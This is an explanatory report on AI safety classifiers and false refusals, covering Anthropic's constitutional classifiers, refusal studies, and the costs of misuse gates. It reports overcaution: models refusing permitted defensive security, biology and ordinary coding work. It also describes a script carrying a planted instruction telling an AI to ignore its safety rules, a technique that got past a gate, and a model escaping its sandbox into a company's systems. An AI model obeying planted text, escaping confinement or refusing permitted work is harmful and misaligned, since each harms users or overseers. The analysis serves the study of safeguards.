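| "Encrypt every file on my former employer's servers and leave a ransom note." | none | Allowed (missed misuse) |

The list blocks three of the five harmless requests and misses one of the two harmful ones. The false refusals happen because the entries are also everyday programming terms. A loop breaks when it stops early, and a payload is the data that a message carries.

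Editing the list mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Removing "break" would let through the question about the loop, but also a request to break into somebody's email. Adding "encrypt" would block the attack on the former employer, but also a lot of legitimate work in cryptography.

The list above matches whole words only. If it also matched parts of words, it would catch "exploits" and "payloads", but it would block the breakfast menu because "breakfast" contains "break". Engineers call such false matches the Scunthorpe problem. In 1996, AOL's obscenity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains a four-letter obscenity.

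Even careful keyword lists need exceptions. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, used eleven attack terms to sort security requests. They matched only whole words, and still added a rule so that "shell" would not match PowerShell, a scripting tool that Windows administrators use every day.

### How a trained classifier works

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of looking up words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the method that Anthropic has built on since. The method starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in plain English about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed topics include listing common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that including allowed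 topics was essential for keeping false refusals down.

A language model without the usual refusal training then writes requests that cover all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rewords these examples so that the training set includes the same request in many forms. The researchers add harmless texts collected from contractors, then train the classifier, a fairly small language model, to give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores. The company sets a threshold, and the software blocks anything that scores above it.

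In the 2025 design, one classifier checks the user's input before the main model answers, and another checks the answer as it streams. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. The software stops the answer as soon as one estimate goes over the threshold, even if the next sentence would have shown the answer to be innocent. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by training the classifier first on the score at each token, then gradually shifting to the highest score so far.

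Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past its prototype, and in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got detailed answers to all ten test questions about weapons. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. The new classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. These figures are for chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological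 and nuclear weapons, the guarded model refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### The design since January 2026

The 2025 output classifier checked the answer without the question, although some answers only make sense alongside it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces an "exchange classifier" that still checks the answer as it streams, but evaluates it together with the preceding conversation. This detected more misuse but took 50% more compute to run.

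To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues run a lightweight check before the more demanding one. The first check is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In their example with two of Google's open models, a probe on the larger model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the smaller model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

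If the probe's score is low, nothing else happens. If it is high, the software passes the exchange to a separate classifier, which is a trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe can raise many false alarms without much harm, because an alarm only leads to a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment, scoring a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a closer look, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

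They compared four designs. In the table, a "serious hole" is a technique that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious holes per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks, as in 2025 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
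| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final design mainly improves on the earlier ones by using less computation. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the 2025 design refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is much smaller. The two designs that used exchange classifiers without a probe refused slightly less than the final one. When trained on the same data, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The differences in security are also uncertain, since the last row of the table is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts.

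Not every gate will have such low refusal rates. These classifiers look for help with weapons of mass destruction, which few users ask about. Legitimate security work is far more common and much more closely resembles the misuse that gates are meant to stop. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 at launch was under 5% of sessions, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

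The low-compute first check can also be broader than Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage for biology is a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology. A second check, which uses more compute, then decides what to do about it.

### How models respond to security vocabulary

The best evidence about vocabulary comes from Campbell and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI. They collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students have permission to work on the systems, so every refusal in the data is a false refusal.

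The study covers Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all from 2024. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusals came from the models themselves, and the study mentions no separate classifier.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of the eleven attack terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others. By task, they refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities and none about analysing logs. Hardening is purely defensive, so its having the highest refusal rate is hard to justify by the danger of the work.

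Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without attack terms as semantically equivalent, but the students wrote them for different purposes. A request that mentions an exploit may well be riskier than one that doesn't, so part of the gap could come from differences between the tasks.

The published percentages also imply that only 118 of the requests contained any of the eleven listed words, and that the models refused 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, almost nine in ten of the total, were of requests that contained no listed word, so a banlist of the eleven would explain very little of the models' behaviour.

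Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by trying to predict the refusals. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random refused request above a random accepted one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only the attack terms and any statement of permission scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. Refused requests also had similar meanings. On average, 32.7% of a refused request's ten nearest neighbours were refusals, compared with 12.3% of an accepted request's. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to attacks, and these include a lot of defensive work.

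The models refused 21.8% of requests in which a student mentioned being on the competition's defending "blue team" or otherwise indicated permission, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models have learned to distrust it because attackers often make the same claim. Distrust is reasonable, since a model can't check who is typing, but an unverifiable claim should have little effect either way, and here it seems to have made refusals of honest users more likely.

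To test whether the statement caused the refusals, the researchers had the refused requests rewritten without it, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Some refusals would have disappeared if the researchers had sent the same text again, and they report no such comparison.

In the study, the models refused 50% of requests that had both an attack term and a statement of permission. By the same arithmetic as before, that is five requests out of ten.

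The researchers' counting method probably makes all of the refusal rates too high. Their software looked for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "could be used for", but the second can easily appear as a warning in a helpful answer. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software counted 50%. Campbell and colleagues accept that their rates are upper bounds.

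The data also consist of single requests, so they can't show whether a longer conversation would have cleared up the misunderstanding. All three models are about two years old, so the study's percentages don't describe the models of December 2026. The study still gives good reason to think that models trained to avoid helping with attacks also avoid helping with defence.

### The keyword charge against Fable 5

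When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, critics said its security gate was just reacting to keywords. Matt Suiche's report that "write secure code" was enough to trigger a refusal is consistent with that criticism. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic, by contrast, says it trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four classes of request, and that it deliberately set an unusually large safety margin for Fable 5. A three-word request about secure code gives a classifier little to use besides the words themselves. With a wide margin, those words could be enough to trigger a block, even though no one had put them on a list.

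Anthropic's change after the Amazon report also suggests a trained system. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its gate should have stopped it from looking for. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The gate now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as one would expect when a classifier is trained to flag a new kind of request and generalises to similar ones.

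The launch gate came close to banning biology altogether, and the effect showed up in independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

Anthropic made its August cut in biology fallbacks by revising the written rules and retraining the classifier. It described permitted uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and generated new training examples from the revised rules.

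Critics were therefore probably wrong about how the gate works, but right that it often behaved like a word filter. The description of how it works comes from Anthropic, which hasn't published the classifiers, so outsiders can judge them only by what they block.

A trained classifier can learn to block harmless requests because of a single word. Suppose that 1,000 of its training examples contain the word "payload" and 900 of those are harmful. The classifier learns that the word alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that a text is harmful. Now a web developer asks for help with a JSON payload, and the rest of the request resembles text that is five times as common in harmless examples as in harmful ones. That lowers the odds to 9 to 5, or a 64% chance of harm, so a threshold of 50% would still block the request.

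If only one in 1,000 real requests containing the word were harmful, the same evidence would put the odds of harm at about 1 to 5,000. The classifier goes wrong because its training examples include a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. It has learned something close to a keyword rule.

The remedy is to train the classifier on many harmless texts that use the same words. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using data that better represents real traffic and generating examples that teach the classifier where the boundary lies. They also fixed a related fault in their probe, which could flag an entire text because one token had an extremely high score. They trained the probe on the average score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single alarming word is less likely to get a text flagged.

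Cybersecurity still appears to be the hardest subject for classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation. As of September 2026, the cybersecurity classifiers had the highest false positive rate of the four.

### Text the user did not write

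According to the same help page, the classifiers check the whole context, including the model's memory of earlier conversations and data from connected services, so a user can trigger a gate without typing anything suspicious.

Steve Klabnik, a programmer known for work on the Rust language, ran into this while developing a small experimental language called Rue. In *Compilers and AI 'cyber' defense*, Klabnik recounts using OpenAI's model Sol to work on the compiler, the program that turns Rue code into something a computer can run. Instead of an answer, Klabnik got a notice explaining that OpenAI takes extra care with cybersecurity requests, though Klabnik doesn't do security work. Klabnik typed "please continue" and got the same notice again. Klabnik reports that Fable behaved the same way.

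When Klabnik asked Sol what had happened, it pointed to the project's tests. Rue's files include fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input to find what makes it crash, and code that deliberately writes outside its allowed memory. Sol described one test as an especially likely cause, a test that writes a single byte too far and passes only if a memory checker detects the error and stops the program. Exploit developers also write past the end of a piece of memory to see what breaks.

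This explanation is plausible, but it is only Sol's guess. A model has no special information about why a separate classifier blocked it, and OpenAI has not confirmed the cause. If Sol was right, the classifier detected a real similarity but missed the important fact that the program under attack was Klabnik's own. Klabnik concedes that it may be good that calling Rue a toy language isn't enough to get a request past the gate. The worry is that individuals won't be able to make their software as robust as large organisations can.

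The alarming text in Klabnik's case was there for a good reason, but in the case described in *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026), somebody seems to have planted it. The pseudonymous researcher veritas studies browser fingerprinting, which recognises visitors to a website by small differences in how their browsers draw images. After collecting such images from 10,000 websites, veritas looked into the script behind one of the images. Like most fingerprinting scripts, it was obfuscated, or scrambled to make the code hard to read.

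Some function names referred to lethal doses of poison and a city's water supply, which have nothing to do with drawing images. The script also contained a fake order, written in invisible characters, telling an AI system to ignore its safety rules and write about biological weapons, malware, drugs and tax evasion. veritas thinks the references to the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 that followed were there to stop Chinese models.

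When veritas asked OpenAI's Astra to unscramble the script and warned that the names seemed deliberately misleading, Astra refused, citing the risks of biological research. It refused again with a setting named Daybreak Blue switched on. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, unscrambled the script when given the same prompt.

The script's author has not confirmed veritas's inference that somebody planted the words to keep AI systems from analysing the script, but it is hard to think of another reason for the invisible passage. The evidence about the gates is thinner. It consists of one script and a few attempts, and it doesn't show whether Astra itself or a separate classifier refused.

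Defenders have good reason to unscramble such scripts. This one contains code that appears malicious and runs only under a particular setting, outside the browser. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classifies malware reverse engineering as benign, but a gate can't apply that policy if it misclassifies the job as biology.

Companies can't solve the problem by exempting files from the check, because a model may act on what it reads in them. Checking the answer could be more accurate here than checking the input, since a correct description of the script would be about browsers and contain no useful biology. But the description would probably have to quote the planted names, so the classifier would need to recognise that they are only labels. An exchange classifier reads the code and the answer together, which gives it enough information to recognise this. Whether it does depends on whether its training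 examples included harmless code with frightening names.

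## Setting the threshold: misuse prevented against work blocked

A lower classifier threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless work. Because harmful requests are rare, stopping one more of them can mean interrupting other people thousands of times.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The company can choose between two gate settings. The looser setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. The stricter setting catches 99% and wrongly blocks 3%.

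| | Looser setting | Stricter setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 990 | 40 more |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 | 40 fewer |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,995 | 299,970 | 249,975 more |
| Harmless requests blocked per harmful one stopped | 53 | 303 | 6,249 for each extra one |

About 98% of the looser setting's blocks are false refusals, as are more than 99% of the stricter one's, even though both settings sound accurate when described in percentages. The stricter setting blocks an average of 303 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, but moving to it from the looser setting blocks about 6,250 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped.

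Mike Loukides, who writes about technology trends for the publisher O'Reilly, explains this trade-off with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of misuse that a classifier catches against the share of harmless work that it blocks, with one point for each possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves a company along the curve. To catch more misuse without blocking more harmless work, it needs a better classifier, which has a higher curve. Loukides wants companies to get as close as possible to the corner where the classifier makes no errors. But a company can't choose a threshold from the curve alone, because the choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

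### When a block is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C the cost of a false refusal, and H the harm the model would add by answering a harmful request. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since the block is a mistake only if the request was harmless. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × H. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

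Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + H) > C, and so the rule is to block when

p > C / (C + H)

If allowing misuse and blocking legitimate work are equally bad, the company should block requests that are more likely than not to be harmful. If allowing misuse is worse, the threshold falls below 50%, and the company also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

The next table applies the rule to invented values of H and C. For the worked example, the last two columns compare the harm that the stricter setting would prevent (40 × H) with the loss from its extra false refusals (249,975 × C).

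| Case | C | H | Block if the chance of harm exceeds | Extra harm prevented | Extra cost of false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $4 million | $2.5 million |
| Greater harm | $10 | $10 million | 1 in 1 million | $400 million | $2.5 million |
| Low uplift | $10 | $1,000 | 1 in 100 | $40,000 | $2.5 million |
| Cheaper false refusal | $1 | $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $4 million | $250,000 |

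The stricter setting is worth its cost in every case except low uplift, where an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. H is small in that case because it includes only the harm that the model adds. The looser setting would still be worthwhile, since it prevents $950,000 of harm at a cost of about $500,000.

A fallback makes a false refusal less disruptive. Anthropic calls an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable", and partly justifies a cautious threshold on that basis. But an attacker gets the weaker model's answer too, so a fallback prevents only the harm that the stronger model would have added. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer who blogs as paddo (2026) cites the system card for Fable 5.1, where every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model.

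The user also has to know that the fallback has happened. At launch, Fable 5 had a further safeguard that made its answers to requests about developing frontier language models less useful without telling the user. Someone who doesn't know this is happening won't know to switch to another model and may build on a poor answer. Willison records that, after an outcry, Anthropic admitted "We made the wrong tradeoff" and made these interventions visible.

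The rule is harder to use when the possible harm is catastrophic. If H is $1 billion and C is $10, the threshold is 1 in 100 million, and no classifier can estimate probabilities that small. The company then has little choice but to block nearly the whole subject. It can avoid this by estimating H more carefully. One answer rarely determines whether an attack succeeds, so H should be the total damage multiplied by the small amount by which that answer raises the chance of success.

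The rule also treats each request as a separate event, although people try again after being blocked. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could restart or rewind whenever the gate blocked it. Stopping 990 harmful requests doesn't mean preventing 990 attacks, because some blocked users will find another wording. Honest users may do the same.

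### Anthropic's case for a wide margin

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. It explained in August that the potential harm from misuse was very large. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

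The probability of harm is also hard to judge from a biology request. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that step could look much the same from a pharmacologist as from a poisoner.

The main argument for the wide margin was speed. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. It had already moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. On launch day, it told Fortune that it wanted to make the model generally accessible "in a safe manner as soon as we could".

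For users, the wide margin looks better than a delay. More than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback and gave people essentially the full performance of Mythos 5. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 still got Anthropic's next most capable model, which is what everyone would have had during a delay. The early release carried a risk, because attackers also got early access to whatever the gate missed.

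The case for the broad gate is weaker when the alternative is a narrower one, because many biologists could then have used Fable 5 itself. The argument from speed also weakens over time. It justifies blocking harmless biology questions while the company improves its classifier, but not indefinitely.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly fallbacks were distributed, with people who work in biology affected more than most. If all users had about the same number of sessions, and 4% of them had a fallback in every session while the rest had none, the average would still be under 5%. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which the only input was "hello!". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s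 Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

Anthropic's second argument for a wide margin concerns jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one specific behaviour. If the gate blocks only dangerous requests, any technique that gets slightly past it produces something dangerous. Blocking a band of harmless requests as well means that a minor jailbreak may produce only an answer that was safe to give anyway. The decision rule omits this benefit because it counts what the gate catches, not how far past the gate a successful attacker gets.

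### The June suspension

The Amazon report tested this second argument. In one case, Fable 5 found a flaw for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit it. The export controls that followed barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

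Anthropic tested whether other models could do what the report described. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only reached into the safety margin and exposed routine defensive work. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat the comparison.

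If the tests are right, the uplift was close to zero, and the decision rule would allow these requests. Anthropic still blocked them, working with the government on the new classifier and accepting its extra false refusals. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

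Anthropic's choice makes more sense in light of the suspension, since some extra false refusals were a minor drawback compared with keeping Fable 5 suspended. Anthropic doesn't say that the government made the new classifier a condition of Fable 5's return. Still, the episode suggests that a company's threshold can depend on how officials may react to a bypass as well as on the harm the bypass could do.

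### Fewer interruptions from August to November

The August update to the biology classifier cut fallbacks by about 85%, which showed that Anthropic could do without much of the original gate. With a cut of that size, the stricter setting in the worked example would produce about 45,000 false refusals instead of 299,970, fewer than the looser setting, while still catching 99% of the misuse.

It is less certain whether Anthropic's gate still catches as much as before. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is not a measured rate. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable for their work.

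Security users saw a similar change in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Yet Anthropic had widened the safety margin for that model. A company can do both only if its classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so that fewer harmless ones fall within the margin.

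The gate still measurably impaired legitimate work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any large difference in their scores should come from the safeguards. paddo notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic attributes the gap in a footnote to cyber safeguards affecting tasks unrelated to security. This gap is a better measure of the effect on legitimate work than a count of complaints, although it comes from only one benchmark.

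In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as those on the previous model. If so, many of the earlier blocks added little protection and resulted from classifiers that weren't yet good enough. This supports both Anthropic's promise in June that the strictness was temporary and the users who said at the time that the gates were blocking far too much.

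Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep that promise. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. False refusals cost the company money when customers leave, whereas much of the harm from missed misuse falls on people who never bought anything from it. A company that considered only its own sales would therefore tend to set its gate too loose. The June suspension gave Anthropic an incentive to be stricter, since it made missed misuse expensive for the company too.

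### The complaints about Opus 4.7

Users complained about false refusals before Fable 5 existed. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports in April 2026 on Claude Code's public issue tracker. The blocked material included structural biology, exercises from a cybersecurity course and prompts in Russian. Some users had an approved exemption for security work, but the gate did not apply it when they used Anthropic's API.

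Users of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, had similar trouble. In the forum post *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a programmer reports that requests to change a setting from true to false and to write "Hello, world!" were blocked, and that blocks became more frequent when the programmer repeated the same prompt. A reply from Cursor in another thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, attributes such blocks partly to the filter reading the whole conversation and codebase.

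These reports show that the errors were real and sometimes absurd, but not how common they were. Thirty complaints in a month could mean that the fault affected only a tiny fraction of Claude Code's users, or that it was widespread and few people reported it.

A stronger objection is that the decision rule gave Anthropic a reason to keep the margin narrow. Cursor advised blocked users to switch to another model, such as Opus 4.6, which had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Attackers could also switch, so as long as Opus 4.6 was available, the new gate could prevent only the extra harm that Opus 4.7 made possible. In Anthropic's favour, the option to switch also made false refusals less disruptive for honest users, and the gate gave the company several weeks of experience with real traffic before it released the much more capable Fable 5.

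### Delays for defenders

In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026) of Talos, the threat research group at the network equipment company Cisco, argues that blocks on legitimate security work delay defenders while attackers carry on unhindered. His main example is a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud model refused the forensic request. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and the switch delayed its response.

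Bianco doesn't say how long the delay lasted or what damage it caused, but the example shows that C can vary enormously. Suppose an ordinary false refusal costs $10, but one in 1,000 interrupts an emergency and costs $50,000. The average cost is then about $60. The stricter setting in the worked example is no longer worthwhile, because it costs about $15 million in extra false refusals and prevents $4 million of harm. A company that overlooks rare emergencies when it estimates C will set its threshold too low.

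Anthropic puts incident response in its benign class and doesn't want to block it. If a gate interrupts that work, the company could reduce the problem with a better classifier, or by loosening the gate for verified security teams, without weakening safeguards for everyone. Neither change helps a team already in an emergency. Bianco advises teams to measure how often their models refuse and to have another model ready.

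### Attackers who can use another model

Bianco also argues that attackers can avoid gates altogether. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have far fewer restrictions than the leading American models, and someone who wants fewer still can remove the safety training from an open-weight model. Bianco reports that state-sponsored groups banned by companies switched to running models on their own machines. A few months earlier, the leading closed models were so much better that defenders could reasonably tolerate the refusals, but Bianco thinks open-weight models have since closed most of the gap.

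If this is right, H is small and the margin should be narrow. In Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, which supports the argument for those particular flaws.

If open-weight models are nearly as good as Fable, attackers and defenders can both switch to them, and defenders lose little when Fable refuses. If Fable is much better, defenders lose a lot, but attackers would also gain a lot from access to it. The case for loosening the gate therefore depends on defenders finding it harder than attackers to switch, as many probably do. Unlike a criminal, a hospital or bank may need approval before it sends data to a new model, and it may have nobody who can run one in-house.

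Attackers' behaviour suggests that the leading models still offer them something. The criminals and spies in Anthropic's September threat report used Claude even though open-weight models were freely available. Convenience may explain some of this, but it is hard to believe that Claude gave them no extra help.

The uplift also depends on the task and the date. By one estimate, the best open-weight models are only about three months behind. If so, a wide margin around a particular ability is easiest to justify in the first few months after release. A company could test the leading open-weight models on each class of blocked request and narrow the margin wherever they have caught up.

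### Limits that change without warning

Loukides's complaint is about predictability. Loukides had used Claude every day for a couple of months to read roughly a dozen technology news sites and list the most important articles. Then Sonnet 5's safeguards blocked the task. Claude suggested that the cause was the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in its own inaccurate description of Hacker News. The same task ran without trouble on Claude Haiku, and a very similar one ran on GPT-5.6.

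Loukides objects that users can't know in advance what a gate will block, and that the rules can change at any time. Loukides, who likes to write programs that test whether large numbers are prime, wonders whether a future gate will treat this as an attack on cryptography. This uncertainty also affects people no gate has blocked. A business may decide not to build a product on a model that could suddenly stop working, and counts of false refusals don't include that loss.

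Companies have some reason to keep gates unpredictable. A precise description of the boundary would help attackers stay just inside it, and a company that learns of a new jailbreak may have to respond before it can warn its customers. Loukides accepts some of the arguments for broad checks, including that an attacker can lead an agent to a harmful result through a series of innocent-looking steps.

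These reasons don't justify complete silence. Anthropic has published its four classes of cyber request and announced the July and August changes to its classifiers. But the classes don't help much with planning, because a user with low-risk dual-use work can't tell from the list which requests will get through.

### Holding a model back

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, an option it had avoided in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development.

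The worked example shows why a company might delay releasing a model instead of widening its margin again. Even the stricter setting misses 10 harmful requests in every 1,000. If each would add $10 million of harm, the total is $100 million, and the model may well be worth more than that to honest users. If a more capable model raises the harm to $1 billion per request, the same 10 misses do $10 billion of harm. The company could lower the threshold until the gate caught nearly everything, but the gate would then block so much ordinary work that releasing the model would have little point.

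The pause weakens any general claim that an early release with a wide margin is better than a delay. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to release Fable 5 early, because it applies to new models and Anthropic had judged in June that its safeguards were robust enough for Fable 5.

Anthropic's competitors will also affect how much harm the pause prevents. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a rival releases an equally capable model with a weaker gate, attackers can use that one, and a longer pause will mainly keep Anthropic's model from its own customers. In his essay, Amodei therefore calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and a slower pace from every frontier developer.

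## What is lost when a gate fires

A false refusal in a chat usually does little harm, because the user can reword the question or ask another model. In an agent session, the same block can destroy unfinished work and stop the session from continuing. If flags build up, the model's provider may also restrict the user's account or their whole organisation.

### The work in progress

A gate can fire while the model is still writing. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use its API, tells them to treat the partial answer as incomplete and discard it. The discarded text may be the start of something harmful, but if the gate fired by mistake, the user loses part of a good answer.

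Ordinary failures destroy less work than refusals do. When a server error or dropped connection cuts off an answer in Claude Code, the program keeps the text and tool calls the model had completed, runs those calls and continues from the results, according to Anthropic's list of error messages. Earlier versions discarded the partial output after a server error. Since software can evidently save half-finished answers, discarding them after a refusal is a choice made for safety rather than technical reasons.

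When a second model takes over in the middle of an answer, the developer has to drop any of the first model's tool calls (requests to run a command, edit a file or use another program) that the developer's software hasn't yet run. The first model's private reasoning is also lost. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that appears in three files, and the gate fires after it has changed two of them. The two edits stay on the disk, but the request for the third is dropped, and the program no longer compiles. Somebody then has to work out how far the agent got. Repeating every step may not be safe, since an agent that has already sent an email or published a package would do it again.

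A refusal can also block later requests in the same conversation. A language model doesn't store earlier calls, so the software resends the conversation each time, and the classifiers check it again. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* instructs developers to remove or reword the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the whole history. If they do neither, the refusals continue. Anthropic's sample code clears the history. In its service for hosted agents, the session goes idle after a refusal.

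Removing the turn that triggered the refusal would save most of the session, but the user has to know which turn it was. Anthropic's refusal message names a policy area, such as "cyber", and gives a one-sentence explanation, but it doesn't identify the passage responsible. That passage may be in a file the model opened an hour earlier. Removing the file would also hinder the model if the task depends on it, as Klabnik's compiler depended on its tests.

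Security researchers using Claude Code in April 2026 had to start again from scratch when a safety gate blocked their sessions. If the gate flagged anything earlier in the conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error every time.

An unattended agent can also stop without anyone noticing. Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a normal response with a success status code, and it marks refused requests in a batch as "succeeded". Monitoring software that counts only errors will miss these refusals. An engineer who leaves a job running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped after 20 minutes.

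### Restricted accounts and organisations

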